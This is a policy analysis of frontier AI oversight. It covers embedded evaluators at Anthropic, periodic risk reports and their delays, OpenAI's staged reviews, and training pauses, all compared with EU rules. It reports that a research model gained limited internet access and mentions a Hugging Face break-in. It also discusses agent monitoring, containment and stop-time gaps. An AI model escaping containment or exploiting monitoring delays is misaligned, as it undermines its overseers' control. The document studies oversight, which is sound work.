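An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They can use internal systems, read documents and question staff, usually from a desk in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and investigate further after a serious incident or a material change. At a minimum, they should examine how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what it lets those agents do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as intended.

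This saves time because the evaluators already know the company's tools and have permission to use them. Most of the two weeks that the earlier release calendar set aside for choosing evaluators and arranging access would be unnecessary. The evaluators can also follow a model through training and test the final version instead of relying on an early copy.

The evidence so far comes from short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were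 often unreliable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more lasting arrangement that began in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members of the METR team have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Six people working for 13 weeks put in 390 working days, compared with 15 in the March trial.

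Anthropic can still redact, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

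#### Inspectors and guests

Charnock and colleagues compare embedded evaluators with the inspectors who work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The comparison works well for timing, since a nuclear inspector needs more than the two weeks before start-up to learn how a plant runs, but less well for authority. An American slaughterhouse cannot sell meat that government inspectors have not passed, whereas METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation.

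In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

Anthropic partly answers this by wanting evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and by working with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR. Neither step gives an evaluator power over a release. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matures, to a government body as a last resort. Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority, but they can still be useful, as the vulnerabilities found in March show.

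Finding enough evaluators may be the harder problem. Placing six resident evaluators at each of the 15 developers the Code might cover would take 90 people, nearly as many as the Code's chairs wanted for the AI Office's whole safety unit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that several organisations could share the work. They also accept periodic visits as a stopgap where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible.

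The Code allows embedded assessments but does not require them. An embedded team could presumably serve as the outside evaluators that a signatory normally needs. But the Code doesn't entitle the team to employee-like access, or to inspect how the company monitors its agents. The AI Office could make better use of such a team than the public can. Anthropic redacted evidence on the grounds that it might help rival developers, which is no reason to withhold it from a regulator that has to protect trade secrets.

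### One report on several models

Anthropic also publishes a periodic report on the combined risks from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three threats: misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the situation on 15 July, when only the company's staff could use its most capable model.

Reporting this way has two advantages over a separate report for each release. Unreleased models are assessed even though no launch triggers an assessment. And some safeguards, such as monitoring internal agents and protecting model weights, apply to many models, so the company can examine them properly once instead of summarising them in every report.

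An outside review came 97 days after the cut-off date. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR tended to agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called their work relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to go on. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

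The reason for the rating matters more here than the rating itself. Strong safeguards that contain one model may also contain a slightly better one, but the argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm weakens with every improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between the cut-off date and the review, so a finding that July's models were too weak to be dangerous is little evidence about those three.

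The section on automated research had the same problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this 113 days after the cut-off.

Such delays have happened more than once. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published at the end of October, described the risk as of summer 2025. In May, METR published its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research.

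#### How it compares with the platforms' yearly reports

The DSA's yearly reports also describe changing risks as of a fixed date. The table compares them with Anthropic's reports, assuming the company publishes its next one in February 2027, six months after the last.

| | Platform's yearly report | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One designated service | Several models, including unreleased ones |
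| Interval | 12 months | About 6 months |
| Outside check | Auditor, required by law | METR, invited by Anthropic |
| Longest wait before the public reads of a new problem | 15 months | About 7 months |
| Can the company stop reporting? | Only if it loses its designation | Yes, by changing its own policy |

Anthropic's schedule is faster, but the platforms' is more secure, and regulators see the platforms' full reports.

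Adding a trigger to the calendar can address the complaint about delays in periodic reports. If a company's argument depends on its models having limited capabilities, it should commit to a new report as soon as a model exceeds a stated level. Anthropic still publishes a system card for each major release, so its periodic reports supplement the assessment of individual models.

Periodic assessment by outsiders can also make companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered misalignment risks from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during the same four weeks. By contrast, the published DSA reports for Instagram and TikTok were once about a year apart. METR's exercise was a pilot, though, and depended on the companies agreeing to take part.

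The Code does not require a report on several models, and such a report cannot replace a Model Report. The Framework covers the whole company but describes only the company's method, so no one has to add up the risks of everything the company runs.

A developer that releases a stronger model every four weeks might never have to apply the Code's six-month rule. A half-yearly report on every model in use would fill this gap, because older models that customers still use would be reviewed regularly. The AI Office could encourage such reports by letting developers reuse the shared parts, such as the description of their security, in each Model Report.

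### A review before each wider use

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, requires a model to pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI mainly relies on keeping the model in a closed environment. When staff start using the model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For release, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

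The work is then spread over months, and a bad result before staff start using the model doesn't conflict with a launch date. For example, on 7 August, 27 days before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by monitoring everything the model did with tools, which it had previously required only for certain training runs and evaluations. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity.

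But a review between stages does not address accidents within a stage, and the first review comes after research, the stage when a model is least understood. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. In September, a month after OpenAI described its stronger controls, a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI has since tightened safeguards at the research stage. Frontier training now runs offline, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

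The 35 seconds start only once somebody gives the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected a problem, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. If those targets still apply, the stop could come about an hour after the problem is detected. The automatic stop avoids this delay, but only for the danger it was built to detect.

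OpenAI also wants a form of review during the research stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

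Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, has a more basic objection. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the state of the science makes disputed judgements about whether a model is safe enough unavoidable. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a limit is easier to apply because nobody has to decide how dangerous a particular model is. For the same reason, a company couldn't use it to decide whether its staff should be using the model it has just trained, so the reviews would still be needed.

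The Code already requires part of this process, but developers can choose whether giving staff access to a model triggers a quick test, and they can delay the full assessment until the model is about to go on the market. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Lifland quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes a stricter rule for the United States, under which companies would have to assess the risks every time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally.

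OpenAI's staged reviews also go beyond what it has described to the EU public. The public summary of its Framework says that OpenAI assesses the risks of models it has released, and of internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. The reviews are therefore largely company policy. If OpenAI wrote them into the Framework and later dropped or weakened one, it would have to explain why to the AI Office.

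### Slowing down

A developer can also delay its work to fit the assessment. The table shows the main pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced between August and November 2026.

| When | What the company held back | Why |
|---|---|---|
| August, two weeks | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hugging Face break-in and signs of Astra's hacking abilities |
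| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | To improve security and alignment |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | To improve its filters against misuse |

Only some of these give testers more time with a model. OpenAI's September pause stopped evaluations as well as training, so for 11 days the company could repair its containment but could not test its strongest models. In August it did better, delaying its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study how models behaved.

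Anthropic's delay came before training began. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

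#### What two or three days measures

Lifland was not impressed by Anthropic's six-week delay. His group's model predicts that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic is delaying only one pretraining run. Its staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, and can presumably use what they learn in the run that starts in January.

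That is a forecast of when AI becomes dangerous, not of how long people have to test a model. Suppose Anthropic's next model needs 90 days of pretraining, 30 days of fine-tuning and 28 days of final testing. The delay would move the start of final testing from day 120 to day 162, and the release from day 148 to day 190.

| Quantity | Effect of the six-week delay |
|---|---|
| Arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland's median) | 2 to 3 days later |
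| Time to prepare before final testing | 42 days more |
| Time to test the finished model | No change |

The 42 days give the people who secure the weights or build harder tests 30 working days, nearly enough for one person to do the 270-hour task from the earlier example. But testers can't test the model until it exists, and if Anthropic later cut final testing to two weeks to catch up with its rivals, the delay would leave them with less time than before.

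Lifland's estimate still matters for assessment. If dangerous capabilities can arrive almost on schedule without a new pretraining run, they may well come from further work on existing models, so Anthropic has to keep testing those models during the delay.

The 14-day wait is shorter but better placed, because it starts when there is a finished model to examine. It contains 10 working days, half the Code's guideline for most tests. Amodei suggests that a law should start with 60 to 90 days, enough for at least two full rounds of testing. In Lifland's model, a wait of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about two weeks. The two-month estimate is based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Anthropic's wait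 applies only to models that advance the frontier.

#### Who pays for waiting

A company that waits loses ground to its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, given that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead. He considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

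Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Embedded evaluators would help most with verification, since somebody inside the company can check whether a paused run has stopped. A legal waiting period for every developer would also reduce the disadvantage of slowing down first, at least among companies under the same law.

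The EU has no such waiting period. A signatory of the Code can release a model the same day it finds the model's risks acceptable. A precautionary delay like Anthropic's is therefore voluntary unless the developer has written the higher standard into its Framework, in which case it would have to wait if it failed to meet that standard.

Delaying releases could also weaken oversight under the AI Act. If Anthropic keeps a finished model from the public for months, its staff may use it in the meantime, and the Act's duties are least certain for a new model that a company uses only for its own research. A long enough delay, even for good safety reasons, could leave the AI Office with less power over Anthropic's strongest model than over the weaker ones it sells.
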